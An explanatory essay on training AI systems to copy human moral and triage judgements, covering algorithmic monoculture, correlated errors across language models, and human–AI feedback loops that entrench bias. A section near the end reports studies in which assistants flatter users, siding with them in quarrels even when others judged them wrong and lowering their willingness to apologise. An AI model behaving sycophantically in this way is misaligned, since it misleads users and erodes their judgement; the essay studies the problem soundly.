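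Speed also helps with repair. The fast system made 200,000 decisions in ten days, and once somebody has corrected it, it can redo them all in another ten. The official would need another 250 days to redo his 5,000. Redoing decisions quickly is a real advantage if they were about unpaid benefits, which can still be paid, but it can't help a patient who died for lack of a bed.

### Memory

People treat similar cases differently. A working paper on criminal justice that Mullainathan co-wrote describes judges who treat the same type of defendant very differently from one another and from one day to the next. A system that can compare each new case with every earlier one gives the same answer to the same recorded facts. This removes much of the noise in human judgement, and few people would defend letting a defendant's freedom depend on which judge is sitting.

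Perfect recall spreads bad precedents as well as good ones. Suppose that eight years ago a consultant refused a bed to a man who used a wheelchair, and wrote in his file that his quality of life was too poor to justify intensive care. Some of her colleagues never heard about the case, others forgot it, and one read the note and was appalled. Let's say the doctors followed her reasoning in 30 of the next 100 similar cases. A system that treats her decision as the rule would follow it in all 100. If she had instead set a good precedent that her colleagues mostly forgot, and they had again followed it in only 30 cases, the same system would have led to 70 more patients being treated properly.

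Human officials bend rules for people they like and people who make a fuss, but also for people the rule plainly wasn't written for. A system that never bends a rule prevents the favouritism, but it also applies the rule to people it wasn't meant for.

Consistency also depends on which cases the system treats as similar. If two patients have identical files, the system treats them alike, even if one is visibly frightened and confused, which a doctor at the bedside would notice and might think important. It may also treat two equally sick patients differently because one left the next-of-kin box empty. The system applies its rule consistently in both cases, but that is no evidence that the rule uses the right features.

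### Knowledge

A moral verdict usually combines beliefs about the facts with a view about what matters. More knowledge should correct verdicts that rest on factual mistakes, and the program in Mullainathan's health study is a good test of this. The program had a sound aim, which was to find and help the sickest patients. But its designers measured sickness by past spending on health care, because those figures were easy to get, and society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. According to Mullainathan, removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help.

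Even here, more knowledge helps only if it is the right knowledge. Another million spending records would have measured the wrong quantity more precisely. Somebody had to realise that spending was not a reliable measure of sickness, and then check how sick the patients were.

The magistrate in a slaveholding society who sends runaways back is acting on a mistaken value. Suppose he recovers 40 of every 100. With a system that knows the roads, the weather, where each runaway's relatives live and what a forged pass looks like, he may recover 90. None of this information counts against his aim. He is no more wrong about slavery than before, but his error now deprives 50 more of every 100 runaways of their freedom.

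The two kinds of error aren't always easy to tell apart. Support for slavery rested partly on falsehoods, so a magistrate who learned the truth might have begun to doubt his job, or he might have found another justification for it. The only way to tell which kind of error someone is making is to correct their factual beliefs and see whether their verdict changes.

A copy can fail that test even if the person it was copied from would pass. The doctor who wrongly thought that nobody over eighty survives intensive care would probably change her practice if a colleague showed her the figures. A formula fitted to her past decisions has learned only that patients over eighty don't get beds. It doesn't contain her belief about survival, so the correct figures wouldn't change its decisions. A large language model that can discuss her reasons might do better, but only if its verdict depends on those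 reasons. Knowledge corrects factual errors in a system that works out what to do from facts and aims, but copying verdicts doesn't necessarily produce such a system.

### Numbers

Running many copies of a system changes how its errors are distributed, even if the expected number stays the same. Suppose each of *N* decisions has a probability *p* of being wrong. The expected number of errors is *Np*, whether or not the decisions are connected. The spread around that number depends on ρ, the correlation between errors. ρ is 0 if one decision being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together.

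Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the error count. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different decisions adds ρp(1 − p) more. Together they give

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the size of a typical departure from the expected number. With 1,000 decisions and a 5 per cent error rate, it grows quickly:

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
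|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

With no correlation, the number of errors will nearly always fall between about 35 and 65. With perfect correlation, there is a 95 per cent chance of no errors and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000.

The last row, perfect correlation, describes 1,000 decisions on cases that look the same to the system. If a new illness appears and 1,000 people with the same test results arrive across the company's hospitals, one system will get them all right or all wrong, while separate doctors would get some right and some wrong. An ordinary week in the sixty hospitals is different because the patients vary, so a system that is wrong about 5 per cent of patients overall will probably be wrong about roughly 5 per cent each week.

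One person can also face the same decision many times by applying to several employers. Suppose 8,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good applicants. If the employers err independently, about 1,083 applicants are refused once, 57 twice and one by all three. If the employers share a model that always makes the same mistake about the same person, all three refuse the same 400 applicants and none refuses the other 7,600. Both cases produce 1,200 wrongful refusals. Sharing the model reduces the number of people refused from 1,141 to 400, but leaves those 400 with no other employer to apply to.

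Whether that is worse depends on how much the third refusal hurts compared with the first, and for jobs, loans and hospital beds it surely hurts much more. A patient refused at one hospital can ask for a transfer and has another chance if the next hospital's doctors judge for themselves, but the company's sixty hospitals would all give her the same answer because they use the same system.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome systemic failure. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decider fails by the share expected if the deciders' failures were unrelated. In the example above, the ratio is 1/20 divided by 1/8,000, or 400. A ratio of 1 would mean no more systemic failure than the separate error rates imply. Because of this division, a set of very accurate systems can still have a high ratio if they all fail the same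 few people.

There is a philosophical argument that being refused everywhere raises a moral problem that a single refusal doesn't. Suppose one employer refuses to interview anyone whose surname starts with Q. The rule is arbitrary, but he has no general duty to choose his staff efficiently, so on this view he wrongs nobody unless he has broken a promise or is using the letter to keep out an ethnic group. Now suppose every large employer buys software that has learned the same rule from its training data. People called Quinn are shut out of a large part of the labour market. An exclusion that severe needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Even an accurate rule might not justify it if the rule's only merit is that it saves employers money. The objection is stronger when the software covers more of the market and when people lose something more important.

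### When everyone buys the same algorithm

Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop if every field has the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can make decisions worse even under ordinary conditions, without any shock comparable to a crop disease.

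Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, however good the evaluators are, there is a slightly better algorithm that both firms will rationally buy, even though both would do better if they both used their own evaluators.

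A small example helps to explain how that can happen. There are three candidates, one excellent and two almost worthless. A human evaluator puts the excellent one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 61 per cent of the time. (Rankings here follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, in which every pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor: 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm.) The chance that a firm hires the excellent candidate is then:

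| Choice | This firm | The other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Only this firm buys the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both buy the algorithm | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and both end up worse off than before. If the algorithm ranks an excellent candidate too low, the first firm hires somebody else and the second firm then uses the same list, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm would assess her independently.

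The loss in this example is small. The excellent candidate finds a job 87.7 per cent of the time instead of 88.4. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives some reason to think that losses of this kind stay limited. It bounds the welfare that a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that in markets of the kind it studies, monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture. Even a market that fills its vacancies with good people can reject the same individuals every time, which is a separate harm that Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention.

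Employers buy their hiring algorithms from a handful of suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies, including over 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, relied on one of them, HireVue. Human prejudice is also common, but it is unevenly spread among employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on American employers in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm rejected because of her race had a better chance at another.

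They also tested whether systems that share parts fail the same people. In three datasets that researchers use to study fairness, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for systems built from the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular jobs, and much depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer made outcomes more alike than retraining the whole model did.

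### How often different models make the same mistake

If different companies' models made unrelated mistakes, a hospital could avoid most of these problems by consulting several of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. If that continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger proportion of those mistakes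 will be the same across models.

Newer measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. The study also took a majority vote of 15 models. If each were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The majority was actually right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which one.

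In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions, and some correlation is inevitable when several forecasters meet the same surprise, but the gap is still large. People who went to the same medical schools and read the same newspapers also share mistakes, so the first row of the table, which has no correlation, makes human judges look better than they are.

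None of these tests was about morality. Researchers can count shared errors on law exams and forecasts because they can check the answers. On a disputed moral question, they can count only how often models agree, and two models that agree may both be right. There is also some evidence that models do not all share a single pattern of error. In Huang's tests of yes-or-no questions, some models leaned towards "no" and others towards agreeing. A hospital that consulted both kinds of model could catch that error, but it would be less likely to catch one that all the models had learned from the same books and websites.

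Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used a random mix of 20 language models, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 per cent would have got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figures don't measure how many were wrongly rejected.

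In the same simulations, monoculture had some benefits for applicants. When each firm had one vacancy to fill, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants had offers from everyone and could choose. Kim and colleagues also found that a shared model reduced the advantage of applying everywhere, which helps people who don't have time to send many applications. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

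The number of people hired in these markets depends on the number of vacancies, just as the hospital's twelve beds will be full whoever chooses the patients. When something is scarce, correlated errors mostly change who goes without. There is no fixed number of loans or paroles to give out, so one mistaken model can also change how many people are refused.

### The case that machines are easier to fix

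Mullainathan replies that a biased machine, unlike a thousand biased officials, can be examined and repaired in one place. He compares what was involved in two of his own studies, one of human bias and one of machine bias.

In the earlier study, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand faxed résumés from a large set of fictitious job applicants to real employers, randomly giving some a distinctively black name, and set up voicemail numbers for callbacks. After months of work, they found that a white name increased callbacks by 50 per cent. They had good evidence of discrimination across the market, but they couldn't tell which firms had discriminated. There was also no obvious remedy, since training people to notice their unconscious bias has a modest effect at best.

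Researchers could study the health program using statistics alone. They could in effect test how it would treat a patient hundreds of thousands of times, and compare its outputs for black and white patients who were equally sick. They built a prototype without the bias, and so did the manufacturer, which hadn't meant to discriminate. When the researchers offered health systems free help with replacing the old program, many accepted. Mullainathan compares the program to a camera calibrated for white skin, which is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

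In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) explain that an algorithm is easier to examine than a human decision-maker because its aim and inputs must be specified much more exactly, which gives an investigator something definite to test. An official who refuses a loan can say, and sincerely believe, that the applicant didn't seem reliable. With an algorithm, the investigator can change only the applicant's race and run it again.

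The best evidence of how much a society might gain comes from bail. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends largely on what he would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict that. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less by chance. The extra defendants whom lenient judges release therefore provide evidence about those whom strict judges jail.

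In the simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as before, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These are upper estimates, because judges in a real court might ignore the algorithm or follow it only when it recommends jail.

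The bail algorithm learned from what released defendants went on to do, not from the judges' decisions. If it had learned to predict who got bail, it would have reproduced the judges' habit of releasing many risky defendants while jailing safer ones. So the study is strong evidence that a machine can improve on human decisions, but it gives little support to a hospital that trains its system on its doctors' verdicts. Even with the algorithm's knowledge, somebody had to choose between less crime and fewer prisoners, which meant deciding how much a night in jail matters to a person who hasn't been convicted of anything.

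Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that his argument depended on "proper regulation", which he said the United States did not have. He wanted companies to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Without these measures, a bias that is easy to find can go unnoticed for a long time. The health program had affected its 100 million people before he and his colleagues published their results.

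The argument also needs a standard independent of the verdicts being examined. Auditors could compare the health program's scores with how sick the patients were. If they compare the hospital's system only with its doctors' decisions, a system that copies those decisions perfectly will pass even though it repeats all the doctors' errors.

Audits also work better when the auditors know what to look for. They check for race and sex bias because of past discrimination and legal requirements. The 400 applicants whom all three employers refuse may share no trait that anyone has a name for, and the shared model could treat every racial group equally while still failing them. One way to protect such people without identifying them is to vary which model makes the decision. There are often several models with the same overall accuracy that misjudge different people, and an employer can pick one at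 random for each decision. Someone misjudged by one model then has a chance with another. But this helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and the measurements from law exams and forecasting aren't encouraging.

The comparison with a thousand separate officials is also a little too convenient, because officials work under written rules, and a supervisor or court of appeal can review their decisions, which may change what all thousand of them do. Machines have the advantage that a correction takes effect immediately and completely, but so does a mistaken update, which all sixty hospitals would receive on the same night.

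So the reply is strongest when people agree on what counts as an error, can measure it without relying on the judgements that the machine copied, and can make the owner fix it. The racial bias in the health program met the first two conditions, and the manufacturer cooperated. The weight that the hospital's system gives to age doesn't meet the first. An auditor could find out in an afternoon exactly how many points a patient loses for being seventy-five, which nobody could have learned from the doctors. The company could change the number the same day, but the doctors, the patients and the auditor might still disagree about what it should be.

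## How people and machines can entrench each other's errors

Comparing the hospital's system with its doctors is useful only while the doctors still judge for themselves. Suppose the system has been running for ten years, and most of the junior doctors learned triage by watching its recommendations. If they now agree with the system about how much age should count, that is poor evidence that the system is right, because they learned the view from it.

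The process is a loop:

1. People's verdicts train a system.
2. The system's answers shift people's verdicts.
3. The shifted verdicts train the next system.

The doctors favoured the accompanied patient in six out of ten close cases, and the system does so in nine. If the doctors move a third of the way towards the system's rate, they will favour that patient in seven out of ten, and the next system will learn from those decisions.

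An exact copy can entrench an error too. Suppose some doctors had started to notice the pattern, and within a few years would have brought it down to five in ten. One of them checks the system's recommendations, finds that it also favours accompanied patients, assumes there is a medical reason, and stops investigating. The error is no larger than before, but it persists when the doctors would otherwise have corrected it.

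### Sad faces, moving dots and financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured the first two steps in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of the bias came from the first block of trials, after which people largely corrected themselves.

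The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of 300 new arrays as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. The bias grew because people's answers were noisy, with only 63 per cent correct. When the researchers trained the program on correct answers, changing just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with the same bias, it classified every array as "more sad".

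Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then did 300 more trials in which they gave an answer, saw the program's answer to the same array, and could change their own. They switched in about a third of disagreements. The answers they gave before seeing the program's also changed. Among these answers, the share of "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block to 61 per cent in the last, about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the program's rate.

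Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the program. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They called 54.8 per cent of the arrays sad, which was not reliably more than the first group did. When another 50 people saw those answers, they changed their own in only 11 per cent of disagreements and acquired no measurable bias.

The human chain passed on a smaller bias than the machine chain, and people may also defer less to other people. To separate these two effects, the researchers showed one group the program's answers labelled as a person's, and another group human answers labelled as an AI's. Both groups became more biased, reaching about 55 per cent in the last block, but less so than the people who knew they were seeing a program's answers. The label had a large effect on how often people switched answers. When people thought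 human answers came from a machine, they switched to them in 32 per cent of disagreements.

None of the tasks asked for a moral judgement. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right, and a program that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points. In a third, they chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After they had looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men, they chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. This task comes closest to a moral matter, since a recruiter with that stereotype may treat applicants unfairly, but it asked people only who was likely to hold the job, not who deserved it.

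The experiments also stopped after the second step of the loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new program on the last group's answers, so they only infer the later steps. They leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

### Advice about right and wrong

Other researchers have tested the second step on moral questions. In an early experiment, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the request. They showed one piece of advice to each of 1,851 Americans but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could later correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice influenced these participants' verdicts. They had probably paid attention to it, so the effect on inattentive users may be smaller.

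Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though less when the decisions rested on negative emotions. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found no significant difference between two trolley cases, hitting a switch and pushing a stranger off a footbridge, in how many people reversed their verdict when a model argued against it. Ikeda's result would suggest fewer reversals in the footbridge case, because people feel horror at pushing the stranger.

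These effects could be politeness that wears off by the next day, so in two preprints from April 2026 researchers tested people again two weeks later. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. 124 people judged twenty dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. People moved towards the principles of the version they had talked to. Immediately after the discussion, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their commitment to rules and by 0.98 in their commitment to good consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The abstract describes the decay as slight, although the gap in commitment to rules had shrunk by about two fifths. Since the dilemmas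 were the same each time, some people may have remembered their answers.

A second experiment in the same paper found that the shift carried over to people's views on contested public policies. The study shows that a model can change people's moral views, but whether either group became more mistaken depends on whether consequentialists or deontologists are right.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and arguments for strictness raised it from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. The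 abstract says the effect strengthened over time, but the further change during those two weeks was not statistically significant.

This chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people repeat a questionnaire, which could explain some of the shift. Teng and colleagues report that they checked for this and ruled it out. Their comparison conversations, in which another chatbot avoided moral topics, are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because the acts used there started with average ratings near the middle and had less room to drift. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed that one was trying to change their minds.

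### When the system takes the user's side

In these experiments, researchers told the model which view to promote. Even without such instructions, ordinary assistants tend to agree with users too much or flatter them, which is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When Reddit posters had asked whether they were in the wrong and other users had judged that they were, the models still took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

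They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either approved of what they had done or criticised it. Those who got approval rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right and about 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who got approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got criticism. The October 2025 preprint of the paper also reported that approval made people less willing to make amends, possibly because the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

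The experiments had no neutral condition, because users tended to read a neutral reply as approval. The results therefore can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. Some of the people in the live chats were presumably right about their quarrels. But people were randomly assigned to each kind of model, and a model that approves of everyone reassures them whether or not they are at fault.

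Flattery also feeds errors back to people, but unlike the hospital's system, it gives each user his own error instead of everybody's. Two brothers can each describe their quarrel to the same assistant and each be told that the other should apologise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, since the four models it tested gave fairly stable verdicts when small details of wording changed, but their verdicts depended heavily on whose point of view the story took.

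The third step follows from how companies train assistants. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In preference training, ratings like these would make the next model more flattering. Telling people that a machine had written the reply lowered their trust in it but not its effect on their judgement.

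### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that if the loop runs many times, people and language models will eventually lead each other to a false belief and then become too confident to abandon it. They define lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives to it fade.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose the people are doctors estimating the share of patients over eighty who survive intensive care. Each doctor learns a little from her own patients, tells the adviser her estimate and hears back a summary of what everyone thinks. She treats the summary as independent evidence, but it includes her own estimate, so she counts that estimate twice. She then reports a more confident estimate to the adviser, which counts it again.

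Let *N* be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means full trust and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. When the adviser broadcasts a belief, each of the N − 1 people takes it up at weight λ₂ and returns it at weight λ₁. After one trip round the loop, its weight has been multiplied by

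(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the product is below 1, old beliefs fade and new evidence outweighs them, so everyone converges on the truth. If the product is above 1, the weight of old beliefs grows exponentially while evidence from new patients accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group stops responding to new patients. At 1.1, a belief that entered at the start has nearly 14,000 times its original weight after 100 trips, whereas one that entered ten trips before the end has 2.6 times. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when trust in each direction is only a little more than a tenth of full trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems may trust each source less when there are more of them.

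They prove that above the threshold the group will certainly settle on a wrong value, where "wrong" means "not exactly right". If the true survival rate is 33 per cent, the doctors could lock in 32.9 or 20. The model also assumes that each person's own evidence is right on average, so the locked-in error starts out as noise. If all the doctors' evidence were biased in the same direction, they would converge on a wrong answer even below the threshold. The loop adds a further problem, because better evidence arriving later would no longer make much difference, and historical moral errors have often needed something new to correct them.

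The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate an authority and 100 people who consulted it about a political or social topic. The authority's opinions were only a summary of theirs. On all four topics, the people's opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. But the simulated people were instructed how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so nothing in the simulation could have moved them back.

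Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations by 167,062 people on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts in people's own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three points they could study where a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

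The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain jobs and so attract more messages about them. The measure also covers what people wrote about rather than what they believed, so a thousand people who all asked about abortion would look uniform even if they disagreed about it completely. Even a real loss of variety would be good if the opinions that disappeared were mistaken.

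### An adviser from 1800

Suppose that in 1800 Britain had acquired a machine that faithfully copied respectable opinion, meaning the views of clergymen, judges, landowners and newspaper editors, and that everyone had consulted it ever since. A Liverpool clerk who keeps the accounts of a slave ship has begun to feel uneasy about his work, and he asks the machine whether he should resign. It answers that the trade is legal, that Parliament has repeatedly declined to ban it, that his family needs his wages and that decent captains treat their cargo well. His vicar would have told him much the same, but the vicar might have had doubts of his own, and an abolitionist pamphlet might have changed his mind by the following year.

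Much depends on the machine's design, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 per cent of people oppose slavery in 1800, and new arguments and testimony would convert another 8 per cent of the population every decade. Suppose also that people move a third of the way towards the machine's position each decade, roughly the rate at which Glickman and Sharot's participants gave way to a program that disagreed with them.

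| Adviser | Opposition to slavery |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches 50% in 50 years |
| Fixed copy of opinion in 1800 | Never exceeds 26% |
| Copy updated every decade | Reaches 50% in about 75 years |
| Updated every decade, but gives only the majority's view | Never exceeds 16% |

In the second row, opposition stalls when the pull back towards 10 per cent cancels each decade's converts. In the third, the machine is always a decade behind, which delays the change by a generation but doesn't stop it. The last row is the worst, because the machine treats opposition as zero while it is a minority view. Regular retraining doesn't help, since every new version learns again that most people accept slavery.

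The calculation assumes that the 8 per cent keep coming, but the machine could also prevent that. An editor might ask it whether to print an abolitionist's letter, and a printer might ask whether the pamphlet would ruin him. Its advice would reflect little of what enslaved people thought, because respectable opinion in 1800 did not include their views. People who had forgotten, or never knew, that the machine had learned from people like themselves would also see its advice as confirmation of their own opinions.

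Still, several things might have changed it. Olaudah Equiano had published an account of his enslavement in 1789, and a machine that weighed evidence, instead of only matching verdicts, might have stopped giving clerks the answer that decent captains treated their cargo well. The same respectable people also said that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated, and a machine that copied how people revise their views, as well as the views themselves, could have detected that this conflicted with their views on slavery. People who didn't trust the machine would have mattered too. Many Quakers already opposed slavery on religious grounds and might have ignored its advice, and the enslaved people who had risen against their owners in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 would not have sought its approval.

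A fixed adviser would also have hindered changes for the worse. In the early twentieth century, many respectable people supported sterilising those they considered unfit. A machine fixed to the moral judgements of 1800 would not have learned that idea from them.

### Training a system to keep up

An earlier project led by Qiu, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tried to build a test for machines in this position. *ProgressGym* argues that existing training methods do not account for change over time, because they fit a model to what people prefer now, including moral blind spots nobody has noticed. The team collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They then trained a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models that stand in for people of the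 past.

The project sets three tasks, each moving forward a century at a time. In the first, an AI system must keep up with the stand-ins' values as they change. In the second, it must anticipate values from later centuries. In the third, which imitates the loop, the system learns from the stand-ins' preferences and the stand-ins then learn from its answers. The score depends on whether the stand-ins' values come closer to those of later centuries or fall behind.

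Qiu and colleagues tried retraining the system every century and projecting past trends forward, which is related to asking what people would come to think. Neither method was consistently better. In the loop task, the best result was 38.6 from retraining and 39.0 from projection. Two other attempts at projection failed because the training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

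A more basic problem with the stand-ins is that Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw any medieval text, so the thirteenth-century model is a modern model with further training on medieval text. The researchers report that their historical models reflect past trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the documents are in English. The scoring also treats later values as better, whatever they are. The researchers make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, which avoids building in their own morality, but a system that correctly anticipated a century of growing cruelty would get a high score.

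### How the same influence could speed correction

The evidence that machines can shift people's moral views also supports a more hopeful argument. If moral errors persist partly because people never hear the arguments against them, making those arguments easier to get should help correct the errors sooner. In 1800, abolitionists had to print pamphlets and carry them from town to town. A clerk today with moral doubts about his work could ask a machine for the best case against his employer, raise objections, get answers and check the facts in one evening, without the employer finding out.

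Some of the experiments suggest that machines can also improve people's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's dots task, an accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answer. By the researchers' measures, the accurate program improved people's judgement as much as the biased one distorted it. Teng and colleagues cite research in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and their own chatbot made people stricter as well as more lenient. In Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, people who talked to a critical model were more willing to apologise. Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may have risen in some of the ChatGPT conversations because users were learning to explore more with the models. They also list fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of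 people among the forces that work against lock-in.

The accurate dots program gave the right answers because the researchers knew them and had programmed them in. Nobody can do that for a disputed moral question. A system can still correct factual mistakes and point out inconsistencies, which would have been useful in 1800. It can also present arguments that its users' friends and colleagues don't make, unless its training has removed those arguments as unpopular.

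People would also have to want the correction. The clerk had already begun to doubt his job, so he might ask for the case against it. The ship's captain would be more likely to ask how to reassure his investors, and an assistant trained on his ratings would soon learn not to mention the cargo.

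## What happens to moral disagreement

The clerk and the captain of the slave ship disagreed, and the captain was wrong. In most of the moral disagreements that a system might copy, it is harder to tell who is wrong. The fourth premise of the argument against copying is that a system inherits human moral disagreement along with human error, and that the stakes of the disagreement then rise. But a single system that gives one answer to each question doesn't contain a disagreement, because its makers have to combine the two sides' views or choose between them before it can answer. The disagreement survives intact only if each side gets its own system.

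### Why two doctors differ

Suppose Dr Shah admits most patients over eighty to intensive care and Dr Moore refuses most of them. Moore may refuse them because she wrongly believes that almost none survive. Or each may know something the other doesn't, because Shah follows up with her patients at home and sees them recover, while Moore works in the clinic that treats those who never do. Or they may agree on the facts but differ in their values, because Moore thinks how many years a patient has left should count and Shah doesn't.

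The hospital should correct a mistake and pool separate knowledge, but if the doctors' values differ, somebody has to decide between them or find terms that both can accept. The files contain a "yes" from Shah and a "no" from Moore in all three cases, so a system trained only to match verdicts can't distinguish these cases, even with ten times as many files.

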